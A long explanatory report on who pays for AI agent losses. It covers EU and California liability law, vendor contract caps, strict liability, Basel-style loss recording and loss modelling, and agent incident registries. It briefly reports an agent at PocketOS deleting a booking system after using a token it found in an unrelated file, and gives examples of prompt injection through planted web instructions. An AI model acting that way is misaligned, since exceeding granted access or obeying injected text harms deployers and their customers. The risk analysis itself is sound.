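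Most losses from agents are purely economic, including mistaken payments, missed sales and staff time. Deleted data is a borderline case because courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion could seek compensation under their contracts with PocketOS. They probably had no contract covering the matter with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so they would have to sue those companies in negligence for lost trade and extra work.

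The retailer faces the same obstacle in a claim against the model provider, because its contract is with the agent vendor and it has lost only money. A court could well dismiss a negligence claim without considering whether the provider tested the update carelessly.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person can claim against a manufacturer they have no contract with, and they don't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends product liability to software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software supplied as an online service among the products the Directive covers. The Directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. Older products remain under the previous law, from 1985.

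The term "manufacturer" includes a company that develops an agent, one that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, and one that develops an agent for its own use. A retailer that built its agent in-house could therefore be a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which may include the provider of the underlying model, can also be liable. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

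Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its home computer, and after an update the agent deletes years of photographs. The family has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Proving both could be almost impossible without access to the vendor's records, so the Directive helps in two ways.

Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as traces and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes this if the family shows that the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.

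The court also presumes causation if the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided the family shows that what it can't fully prove is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The vendor also can't rely on a liability cap in its terms, because no contract can limit the family's rights under the Directive. If the vendor and the model provider are both liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves,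 perhaps with the help of a Shapley calculation. A court may reduce the award if the family was also at fault.

Almost none of this helps businesses. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes both the retailer and PocketOS. The damage must also be death, personal injury, property damage, or data loss. ActuIA points out that the Directive doesn't cover money an agent loses, although it does cover financial losses that result from one of these kinds of damage.

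The Directive gives self-employed people limited protection. A laptop used for both work and family life is protected, because the Directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. The files on it lose protection if the owner uses them for work. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave users of an agent like OpenClaw without a manufacturer to sue.

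### The withdrawn directive and the autonomy defence

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI. It would have helped more businesses because companies could have used it as well as individuals, though it wouldn't have overridden national limits on pure economic loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

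*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026. Socialist and Green members urged the Commission to bring back liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems and doesn't give the retailer a claim for its refunds. For now, European businesses have to rely on contracts and national law.

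In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46* through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025). The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law makes a limited change. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and described the bill as a way to rule it out in advance. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

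If the retailer sued its vendor in California, AB 316 would bar the vendor from arguing in its defense that the agent decided on the refunds by itself. The vendor could still argue that the retailer's vague instructions caused most of the loss, and use the replays as evidence. AB 316 also wouldn't stop it from relying on a liability limit in its contract.

### What the vendor's contract pays

Business software contracts commonly combine several limits on liability. A *liability cap* sets the most the supplier will pay, often an amount tied to the customer's recent fees. An exclusion of indirect or consequential damages typically removes liability for more remote losses, such as sales lost when customers later shop elsewhere. A *sole remedy* clause makes a stated remedy, such as a credit or a repair, the only one available for a particular failure. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another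 party's losses from specified events, often claims by outsiders. For example, a vendor might promise to cover copyright claims against its customers and require customers to cover claims that arise from how they use the product.

Suppose the retailer pays its vendor $20,000 a month. The contract provides a credit of 20% of the monthly fee if an update makes the agent materially less accurate, and makes that credit the sole remedy. The replays show a large drop in accuracy after the update, so the retailer qualifies:

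$20,000 × 20% = $4,000

The retailer bears the other $14,000 of the update's share of the loss. The vendor deducts the $4,000 from the retailer's next bill instead of paying it in cash, so the retailer may lose the credit if it leaves the vendor.

The replays prove that the retailer is entitled to the credit, but the credit would be $4,000 whether the update's share was $2,000 or $34,000. If the contract had no such clause, the retailer could claim the full $34,000, and the vendor could try to reduce that by pointing to the instructions.

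If the overall cap equals a year's fees, it is $240,000, several times the retailer's loss, so a manager who checked only that figure would wrongly think the retailer well protected. The indemnity doesn't help either, because no outsider has made a claim. The retailer would do better to negotiate a different remedy, such as repayment of wrong refunds up to $50,000 a year, and accept a higher fee for it.

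Courts don't always enforce these limits. In England, for example, a court can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, and suppliers generally can't exclude liability for their own fraud. But judges are usually reluctant to rewrite a bargain between two businesses, especially if the customer could have negotiated or bought elsewhere.

The provider that released the update may pay less than the vendor. If the vendor's only loss is the $4,000 credit, that is roughly the most it can claim from the provider, and the provider's terms may reduce that amount further. The retailer bears most of the cost because each contract in the chain limits what the supplier has to pay its customer.

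### Strict liability for agent harms

Under *strict liability*, a party pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Supporters want AI companies to be liable for damage as other manufacturers are. In the October debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house.

The economic argument is that what a vendor expects to pay affects whether it tests its updates. Suppose testing each update against the retailer's own instructions would cost the vendor $10,000 and would have caught the problem. A vendor that expects to pay only a $4,000 credit saves money by skipping the test, but it would run the test if it expected to pay the update's $18,000 share. The California committee similarly argues that liability in general gives companies a financial reason to invest in testing and monitoring.

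Strict liability also makes claims simpler. A customer who sues for negligence has to show what a careful AI company would have done, which is difficult when testing practices are new and change quickly. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the customer still has to prove that the agent caused the harm and, under a law like the EU Directive, that it was defective.

Opponents worry about charging companies for risks they can't control. A model provider may have thousands of business customers and never see their instructions. In the refund case, suppose the retailer could have written clear instructions for $1,000, and that with them the update would have added only 25 wrong refunds, worth $2,000. The retailer could then have prevented most of the loss more cheaply than the vendor, and with clear instructions in place, the vendor's $10,000 test would not have been worth running.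 If the vendor had to pay for every wrong refund, the retailer would have little reason to spend the $1,000. The vendor would also have to raise its prices, so customers with clear instructions would subsidise those without them.

Reducing liability when the claimant is partly at fault, as the EU Directive allows, answers much of this objection, but it brings back the dispute over each side's share that strict liability was supposed to simplify. How much this matters depends on who is claiming. A retailer can choose between a cheaper contract with a small credit and a more expensive one with better protection. Someone who loses money because a stranger's agent made a mistake never had that choice, so the case for strict liability is much stronger for harm to outsiders than for losses between businesses.

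Even for outsiders, lawmakers would have to decide which company is strictly liable. The deployer is the easiest for a customer to identify, and it chose to use the agent. But a small retailer may be unable to inspect the model, delay an update or negotiate its supplier's terms. If the law made the retailer strictly liable to customers without changing those terms, the retailer would pay in full for failures that only its suppliers could have prevented. Trout and colleagues want governments to reduce this kind of legal uncertainty, partly so that companies can learn from incidents.

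## Recording the loss by the rules banks use

The retailer can recover only the vendor's $4,000 credit, and it now has to record the loss. If it writes "refund problem, $42,000" in a spreadsheet, a reader next year won't know whether the figure includes the investigators' fees or subtracts the credit. Another department might record a similar loss by different rules, and the retailer couldn't then meaningfully add the two figures.

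Banks have the most developed rules for recording losses from errors, mainly because regulators forced them to. A bank must hold *capital*, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the 2000s regulators extended this requirement, which already covered bad loans and falling markets, to frauds, botched transactions and computer failures. They needed comparable figures for these losses, and the rules had to be strict because a bank that left losses out might be able to hold less capital. The losses can be huge. *How to spot outliers* (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026) cites $4.9 billion lost in a rogue-trading scandal at Société Générale in 2008 and more than $6 billion lost at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, after a misconfigured model had understated a portfolio's risk for months.

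The current international rules are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, a measure of a bank's size and riskiness. The committee is a group of central banks and supervisors from the main economies, and its standards bind a bank only if the bank's jurisdiction adopts them. A retailer doesn't have to follow them, but it can copy the parts that suit it.

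### What counts as an operational loss

The standard defines *operational risk* as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal costs such as fines and settlements, but excludes damage to reputation and bad strategy. The wrong refunds therefore count as operational losses, but any sales lost because bad press about the agent drove customers away would not.

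A supervisor can ask a bank to sort its losses into seven *event types*. An agent could play a part in any of them.

| Event type | An example with an agent |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An employee has the agent refund a friend's fake order |
| External fraud | A stranger plants instructions on a web page, and the agent sends him money |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their age |
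| Clients, products and business practices | An advice agent recommends unsuitable investments |
| Damage to physical assets | An agent mismanages a cooling system and ruins the servers |
| Business disruption and system failures | An agent deletes a booking system, and the firm can't trade |
| Execution, delivery and process management | An agent pays refunds that customers weren't owed |

The list has no type for AI, and it can put losses that look alike under different types. "Model errors" fall under clients, products and business practices, as an example of a flawed product, while "model / system misoperation" falls under execution, delivery and process management. A bank that recorded only the event type would struggle to work out how much its agents had cost.

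The committee has already dealt with a similar problem with climate change, which might cause losses of several types, such as flood damage to physical assets, a power cut or a lawsuit over misleading "green" investments. It kept the seven types and suggested that banks flag any loss whose root cause could be climate-related. A flag for agents would work in the same way. Supervisors can also add finer labels within a type. For example, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki note that the European Banking Authority's 2025 reporting requirements include a new taxonomy for failures in valuing trades.

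Some operational failures show up as bad loans or trading losses. Suppose a lending agent skips an income check and the borrower defaults. If the bank already accounts for the default in its capital for credit risk, it leaves the loss out of its operational data to avoid counting it twice. Operational losses related to market risk are included in that data. If an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 and the price falls, the bank records an operational loss, even though the market determined the amount.

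### Grouping, thresholds and dates

Banks must group all losses with a common trigger or root cause into one event. The standard gives the example of a data breach after which a bank reimburses many defrauded customers. Grouping matters because the minimum size for an event is €20,000, which national supervisors may raise to €100,000 for larger banks. A single $80 refund is below that minimum, but 525 such refunds with the same cause add up to a $42,000 event.

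The retailer's event is slightly too broad, because 25 of the 525 refunds would have gone wrong even with the old model and clear instructions. The retailer can't reliably identify those 25 from the replays, so it leaves them in and notes that about $2,000 of the loss has another cause.

A threshold can also hide an agent's losses completely. Suppose an agent wrongly pays $80 in 1% of 200,000 cases a year, each time for a different reason. The losses total $160,000, but each error is a separate event too small to record. That may be tolerable for a bank regulator, who worries mostly about large losses, but not for a manager deciding whether to keep the agent. The retailer should record every wrong refund it finds and apply a threshold only when it compares itself with other firms.

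The opposite mistake is to group too much. If "the model makes mistakes" counted as a root cause, a year's errors would become one event, and any estimate of how often losses occur would be useless. The standard requires banks to have a written policy on grouping. The retailer's policy could be to group errors that share both the failing step and the change that caused the failure, such as a model update or a new instruction.

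Each event has at least three dates: when it began, when the bank discovered it, and when each cost entered the accounts. Suppose the first wrong refund went out on 2 March, the retailer noticed on 10 March, and the investigators' bill arrived in April. The eight days before discovery are worth tracking because an agent can repeat an error until somebody notices.

A bank uses accounting dates to assign each cost to a year. To apply the €20,000 threshold, it adds up an event's costs and recoveries across all the years in its data. An event with losses of €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next therefore counts, although neither amount reaches the threshold alone.

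An error gets a discovery date only if somebody notices it. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki inserted artificial faults into a bank's daily records of 183 credit-derivative trades. All six statistical methods they tested missed every "stale" value, where a broken feed repeats an old number, because the old number looked normal. A simple fixed rule caught them all. A wrong $80 refund looks just as normal in the payment records, so the retailer needs to review some ordinary-looking cases as well as the alarming ones.

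### Booking the refund week

A bank's gross loss includes direct charges against its profits, outside costs directly linked to the event, and the cost of restoring things to how they were. It excludes general maintenance contracts, insurance premiums and improvements made after the event. The retailer would therefore count what it pays an engineer to reinstall the old model, which is a repair, but not $1,000 spent on writing clearer instructions, which is an improvement.

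Suppose the retailer paid outside investigators $9,000 to reconstruct the week and run the replays.

| Item | Treatment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 525 wrong refunds | Direct charge | $42,000 |
| Outside investigators | External cost of the event | $9,000 |
| **Gross loss** | | **$51,000** |
| Vendor's credit | Recovery | −$4,000 |
| **Net loss** | | **$47,000** |

The other 475 refunds are an ordinary business expense.

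The retailer can't subtract the $4,000 credit yet because, under the standard, a bank may deduct a recovery only after it has received payment. The retailer's net loss is $51,000 until the vendor sends a bill reduced by the credit. If the retailer leaves the vendor and forfeits the credit, the net loss stays at $51,000.

How a supplier compensates a bank also affects what the bank records. If the supplier pays for the damage directly, the bank has no operational loss. If the bank pays and the supplier reimburses it later, the bank records a gross loss and a recovery. Two banks could suffer the same agent failure and report different gross losses because their contracts differ. Anyone comparing the agents would need to know what both the bank and the supplier paid.

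The retailer's staff also spent $6,000 worth of time on the investigation. The standard includes "costs incurred as a consequence of the event" but doesn't mention salaried staff's time. The event didn't raise their salaries, so the better reading is that the $6,000 doesn't count, though overtime would.

But if the retailer ignored staff time altogether, an investigation by its own employees would look free compared with one by outsiders. The retailer should record the $6,000 of staff time next to the loss without adding it to the total. A manager deciding whether to keep the agent can then add it, for a cost of $53,000, if the staff had other useful work to do.

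Banks' rules are a worse guide to the cost of lost data. If a bank doesn't repair or replace a destroyed asset, it records a loss equal to the asset's book value plus any clean-up costs. A database that a firm built itself usually has little or no book value. A firm whose agent deleted such a database could therefore record a large loss if it rebuilt the data but almost none if it didn't. The rules' list of included costs also omits lost sales, so the recorded loss from an outage may be much smaller than the economic loss.

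#### Losses that are still uncertain

A *provision* is a charge against this year's profits for a payment a firm will probably have to make later. Banks count a provision as a loss immediately and adjust the amount later. In the standard's example, a bank sets aside €1 million for a legal case in 2018 and records a €1 million loss that year. When it settles for €1.2 million in 2019, it records the extra €200,000.

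A company whose agent deleted its clients' records could make a provision for the claims it expects those clients to bring. International accounting standards don't allow provisions for future operating losses, so the company would have to rely on capital or insurance to cover mistakes the agent might make next year.

How a bank records an overcharge depends on when it repays customers. Suppose a bank's agent overcharges customers by $50,000. If the bank repays them in the same accounting period, it has no operational loss, because it has only returned money it shouldn't have taken. If it repays them in the next period, the $50,000 counts as a *timing loss*, because the first period's accounts overstated the bank's income. The bank can't treat the earlier overcharge as a recovery.

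### Near misses

A *near miss* is an error that could have cost money but didn't. It is too small for a loss dataset with a €20,000 threshold, but it may have the same cause as a later disaster, so many firms keep a separate list. Suppose that a month before the update, a supervisor happened to see the agent preparing ten refunds for late parcels and cancelled them. The retailer should record the potential loss of $800 and that the supervisor noticed by chance, because an error caught by chance is more likely to get through next time than one caught by a routine check.

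The retailer should treat near-miss data with some caution. A department that reports 50 near misses may be more dangerous than one that reports five, or it may just be more honest about them. If managers punish people for reporting, the number of reports will fall without the agent getting any safer. The potential loss from a near miss is an estimate of what the retailer could have lost, so it should be recorded separately from actual losses.

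### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Conventional software can also cause very large losses, as it did at the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital in 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function still on the eighth server. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and never tested Power Peg again.

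On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending new orders for trades it had already completed. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes the system made over 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

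Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If someone had acted on them in time, the event could have been a near miss.

Knight had an earlier loss in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A loss record that gave the cause only as "test data" would have encouraged this narrow response. Adding the lack of controls on outgoing orders to the record would have identified the weakness that nearly ruined the firm ten months later.

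Knight wasn't a bank, but its loss is a good test of the Basel categories. It was an operational loss, although share prices determined its size. It fits "execution, delivery and process management" better than "business disruption and system failures". The second category lists software as an example, but Knight's software kept running and carried out trades that nobody wanted. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki also place incorrect model implementation and other system-level deficiencies under execution, delivery and process management.

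Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) announced in October 2013. The penalty had the same root cause as the trading loss, so under the Basel rules both would belong to the same event, bringing the total to over $472 million. The trading loss would be recorded in 2012, and the penalty in the year when Knight first made a provision for it. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki put the trading loss at $440 million, $20 million less than the SEC's figure.

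### Extra fields for an agent's loss

Knight's trades were clearly errors, and engineers could trace them to one server and one old function. A record of an agent's loss needs more detail. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose that firms keep a register of their agents, similar to the register banks keep of their models. It would rank each agent by its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and its *blast radius*, or how much its actions can affect. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

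The same information belongs in the record of each loss. The retailer could add these fields to the ones banks use:

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the refund week |
|---|---|---|
| Agent flag | Finds agent losses in all seven event types | Yes |
| Model version | Connects losses that share an update | The updated version |
| Autonomy | Shows whether a person approved the action | Nobody approved individual refunds |
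| Permissions | Shows what else the agent could have done | Up to $500 a refund, with no weekly limit |
| Reversibility | Shows what the firm could undo, and how quickly | The retailer could ask for the money back but chose not to |
| Disputed share | Preserves the reviewers' disagreement | 150 refunds worth $12,000, half of it in the loss |

The permissions field should list everything the agent could do, including permissions it didn't use. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an attacker may activate dormant permissions. At PocketOS, the agent activated one without an attacker when it found a token in an unrelated file.

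A yes-or-no entry for reversibility would leave out too much. Nagaraj and Lee define the severity of a harmful action as

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

where recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If a firm notices 80% of wrongful deletions in time and can repair 90% of those, its recoverability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. On average it suffers 28% of the full harm. Separate entries for detection and repair would show the firm whether to spend money on better alerts or better backups.

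The disputed share has no equivalent in the Basel fields. A bank takes its losses from its accounts, and there is seldom doubt that a fraud or a misdirected transfer was a loss. The retailer's accounts show only $80,000 of refunds. The $42,000 is a judgement based on a sample, so someone who later checks the ledger won't find that figure there.

The gross loss was between $45,000, if every disputed refund was proper, and $57,000, if every one was wrong. The net loss was between $41,000 and $53,000.

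### How past losses affect a bank's capital

Under the Basel standard, a bank's loss record helps determine how much capital it needs. The calculation starts with the *business indicator*, a measure of business volume based on three-year averages of the bank's interest, fees, trading results and similar items. The *business indicator component*, or BIC, is 12% of the first €1 billion of that indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €270 million.

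The bank then adjusts the BIC for its own losses, net of recoveries, over the past ten years:

loss component (LC) = 15 × average annual losses

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

capital for operational risk = BIC × multiplier

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm. The multiplier rises with losses, but less than proportionally. If LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets equals *e*, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank needs capital equal to its BIC. If LC is twice BIC, 2^0.8 is about 1.74, and the multiplier is ln(1.72 + 1.74), or about 1.24. A bank that had lost nothing in ten years would have a multiplier of about 0.54.

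Suppose the bank with a BIC of €270 million has lost an average of €18 million a year. Its loss component is also €270 million, so its multiplier is 1. If a single event costs it €180 million, its ten-year average doubles to €36 million and its capital requirement rises to about €335 million. The event stays in the average for ten years. For a bank that starts with a multiplier of 1, a small loss raises the requirement by about 44 cents per dollar, so a loss the size of the retailer's $47,000 would add about $21,000.

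For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is normally fixed at 1. National supervisors may also fix it at 1 for every bank, so that past losses don't affect capital at all. The European Union has done this. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, banks with an indicator above €750 million must still keep ten years of loss data. British and Australian regulators also chose a multiplier of 1. Canada counts past losses, with a threshold of 30,000 Canadian dollars, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. (ORX is an association through which financial firms share data on operational losses.)

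US rules are about to change, but for now the largest banks calculate their capital in two ways, one of which relies on their internal models (Orrick, 2026). Past losses therefore affect their capital through those models instead of a standard multiplier.

In March 2026 three federal agencies proposed to abolish this system. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a requirement based on business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management, and mentions no adjustment for a bank's own losses. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* notes that banks would still have to collect and report loss data. Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.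 The existing system applies until a new rule takes effect.

A fixed multiplier is simpler, and it prevents one large loss from raising a bank's capital requirement for a decade. But two banks of the same size then need the same capital even if one loses ten times as much through errors. Banks would use the loss data mainly to manage their operations, as the retailer would.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

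Nagaraj and Lee find that banks' arrangements for overseeing models apply to agents with little change. For example, a firm can separate the people who build an agent from those who assess its risks and those who audit both. Most of the recording rules also apply, including those for gross and net loss, grouping by cause and the separate dates.

The ten-year record is a poor fit for a retailer's agent, which may run on a new model within months. Under the Basel standard, loss data is most relevant when it has a clear link to a bank's current technology. But a firm that could drop old losses after every update could clear its record each time. Banks have a similar incentive, so they need a supervisor's approval to exclude a loss event and have to show that it is no longer relevant to their risks. The retailer could keep every loss on record permanently and exclude one from its forecasts only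 after replaying the old cases on the new model and finding that the error no longer occurs.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that agents have no analogue of capital. They argue that capital works for a bank because its losses are all in money, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and later income can make up for a financial loss. An agent might leak credentials, misdirect a payment and break a compliance rule in a single session, and there is no defensible way to convert those harms into one figure. A firm's safeguards aren't interchangeable either, since an hour of human review can't replace a backup. Some harms are also irreversible, such as the leak of a dataset, which no reserve can undo.

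They conclude that a firm must prevent irreversible harm, for example by removing the agent's ability to cause it. They also prove that, in their model, no amount of detection or rollback can reduce the risk of such harm to an acceptable level. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which is realistic for an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds but not for one that has to wait for a supervisor's approval.

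The argument is convincing about harm but much weaker about money. Banks also leak data that nobody can retrieve, and the Basel rules still count the resulting fines, settlements and repair costs when setting how much capital a bank must hold. Capital doesn't undo the leak, but it helps the bank stay solvent and compensate the people affected. A deployer can hold a reserve against its agent's mistakes for the same reason, and the retailer could easily have set aside $47,000. Nagaraj and Lee draw their comparison mainly from capital for bad loans, where the loss is financial from the start. Operational risk, which has always included harms that money can't reverse, is a closer match for agents.

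A reserve is most useful when the deployer itself bears the loss and can replace what it lost. It helps a family much less when an agent has deleted their photographs, so there is still reason to prevent such errors even if the vendor could pay for every one.

Reserves are also hard to size for accumulation risk, which Nagaraj and Lee argue doesn't shrink as more agents use the same model. The retailer's own loss record would be little help with this kind of failure, because it might contain no earlier examples.

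## Estimating how often losses occur and how large they are

The retailer wants to know how much the agent is likely to lose next year, but it has recorded only one loss event, in the agent's first year. Next year might bring no losses or three, and any one of them could cost far more than $47,000. Forecasters usually estimate frequency and severity separately because the evidence for each is different. For example, tests can show how often an agent makes mistakes, while its permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do.

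### A random number of losses of random size

Banks call this method the *loss distribution approach*. Selvaratnam, Bastide and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables*, describe it as a random sum:

annual loss = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N

Here N is the number of loss events in the year, and each S is the cost of one event. A bank picks one probability distribution for N and another for the costs, and fits both to its records. It does this separately for each type of event in each line of business, then adds up the results.

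Most banks model the number of events with the *Poisson distribution*, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is two-thirds of an event a year, the chance of no events in a year is 51%, of one event 34%, of two 11%, and of three or more 3%. Banks model the cost of each event with distributions in which most losses are modest and a few are enormous, such as the lognormal or the Pareto.

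A year's total loss usually has no simple formula, so a computer simulates it. The program randomly draws how many events occur in one simulated year, draws a cost for each and adds up the costs. One year might have no events, and the next might have two that cost $40,000 and $100,000, for a total of $140,000. After 100,000 such years, the average of the totals is the expected annual loss, and the highest totals show how large losses could be in a bad year. Banks set their capital using the 99.9th percentile, the amount that a year's losses would exceed only once in a thousand years.

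Multiplying average frequency by average severity gives the average total loss without a simulation, as long as the number of events is unrelated to their size.

Selvaratnam and colleagues point out that real losses often break the model's assumptions. One shock can trigger several losses, and a firm that fixes a recurring computer fault is less likely to suffer it again, whereas in a Poisson process past losses don't affect the chance of future ones. With agents, a faulty update may cause several kinds of error at once, and a retailer that has just rewritten its refund instructions is probably safer than it was the week before.

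### Why regulators dropped banks' own models

Under the Basel II rules of the 2000s, banks that met strict criteria could use their own models, known as Advanced Measurement Approaches, to set their capital for operational risk. Regulators gave banks a lot of freedom in building them because they wanted to encourage a young discipline to grow, and a wide range of practice emerged, according to a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

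That freedom became the main complaint about the models. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish them because they were complex and hard to compare, and had eroded confidence in banks' capital figures. A small change in the loss data could also change a model's result dramatically. A bank with about ten years of records had to estimate a loss it expected once in a thousand years, so its estimate depended heavily on the distribution it assumed for the largest losses. It had few large losses to check that assumption against.

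In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016) argued that the proposed formula had worse faults than banks' internal models, because it was unstable and insensitive to risk. They wanted regulators to keep the models but standardise how banks built them. Regulators instead agreed in December 2017 to replace the models with a revised standard formula (BIS, 2017), although the largest US banks still use the models for now.

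Banks still use the method internally. Selvaratnam and colleagues, some of whom work on stress testing at BNP Paribas, note that stress tests often look at the median year or the worst year in ten. A bank can check those figures against experience, which it can't do with a loss expected once in a thousand years.

A deployer should expect this problem to be worse, because it has less data than a bank and its agent changes more often. The loss distribution approach is still a sensible way to organise an estimate of an agent's losses, particularly the average. But two competent modellers could reach very different figures for the agent's worst year, so anyone given such a figure should ask what the modeller assumed about the largest losses.

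### Records held by firms and insurers

The retailer's own records show what the refund week cost and how many cases the agent handled that year, which was 200,000. Without this *denominator*, nobody can tell whether ten failures are a lot. But one firm sees few loss events and records only those it notices.

A firm can also look for warning signs in traces from runs that caused no loss. Xu and colleagues score each action on features such as how irreversible it is and how much it could affect. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score identified the more dangerous of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less transparent model was right 68% of the time. Scores this weak can help a firm choose which traces to read, but they are a poor substitute for a record of losses.

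Insurance claims would be a much better source on cost, because somebody has investigated each claim and put a dollar amount on it. But Xu and colleagues had no settled agent claims to work from, and lawsuits are not an adequate substitute. Trout and colleagues note that many lawsuits end in private settlements and others take years to resolve.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that records the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause of each incident. They cite a project in which insurers and American anaesthetists pooled closed malpractice claims to work out safer practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate from anaesthesia fell by about 90%, to 1 in 100,000, and the project gets much of the credit. But insurers of a new risk have often kept their data to themselves, hoping to price the risk better than their competitors.

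### Public collections of incidents

The most relevant public collection is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which dates from September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

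The registry separates events that harmed somebody from demonstrations that harm was possible. It also codes how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
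| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

Somebody suffered harm in 38% of the registry's records, but Kumar and colleagues stress that the registry has no denominators and so can't support estimates of failure rates. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would have dropped to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

Patterns in the records can also be misleading. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. These groups aren't directly comparable, because the records about assistants are mostly flaw reports and demonstrations, while many of those about autonomous systems describe real incidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.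 That adjustment relies on some very small groups, so neither comparison shows whether autonomy increases the risk of harm.

The registry is even less useful for estimating how large losses are. So few sources reported a financial loss that the researchers left losses out of their analysis. Each event also counts as one record, whether it affected one person or thousands.

The AI Incident Database is larger and covers all kinds of AI. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). So its entries include a fatal car accident and a wrongful arrest, and some involve no loss.

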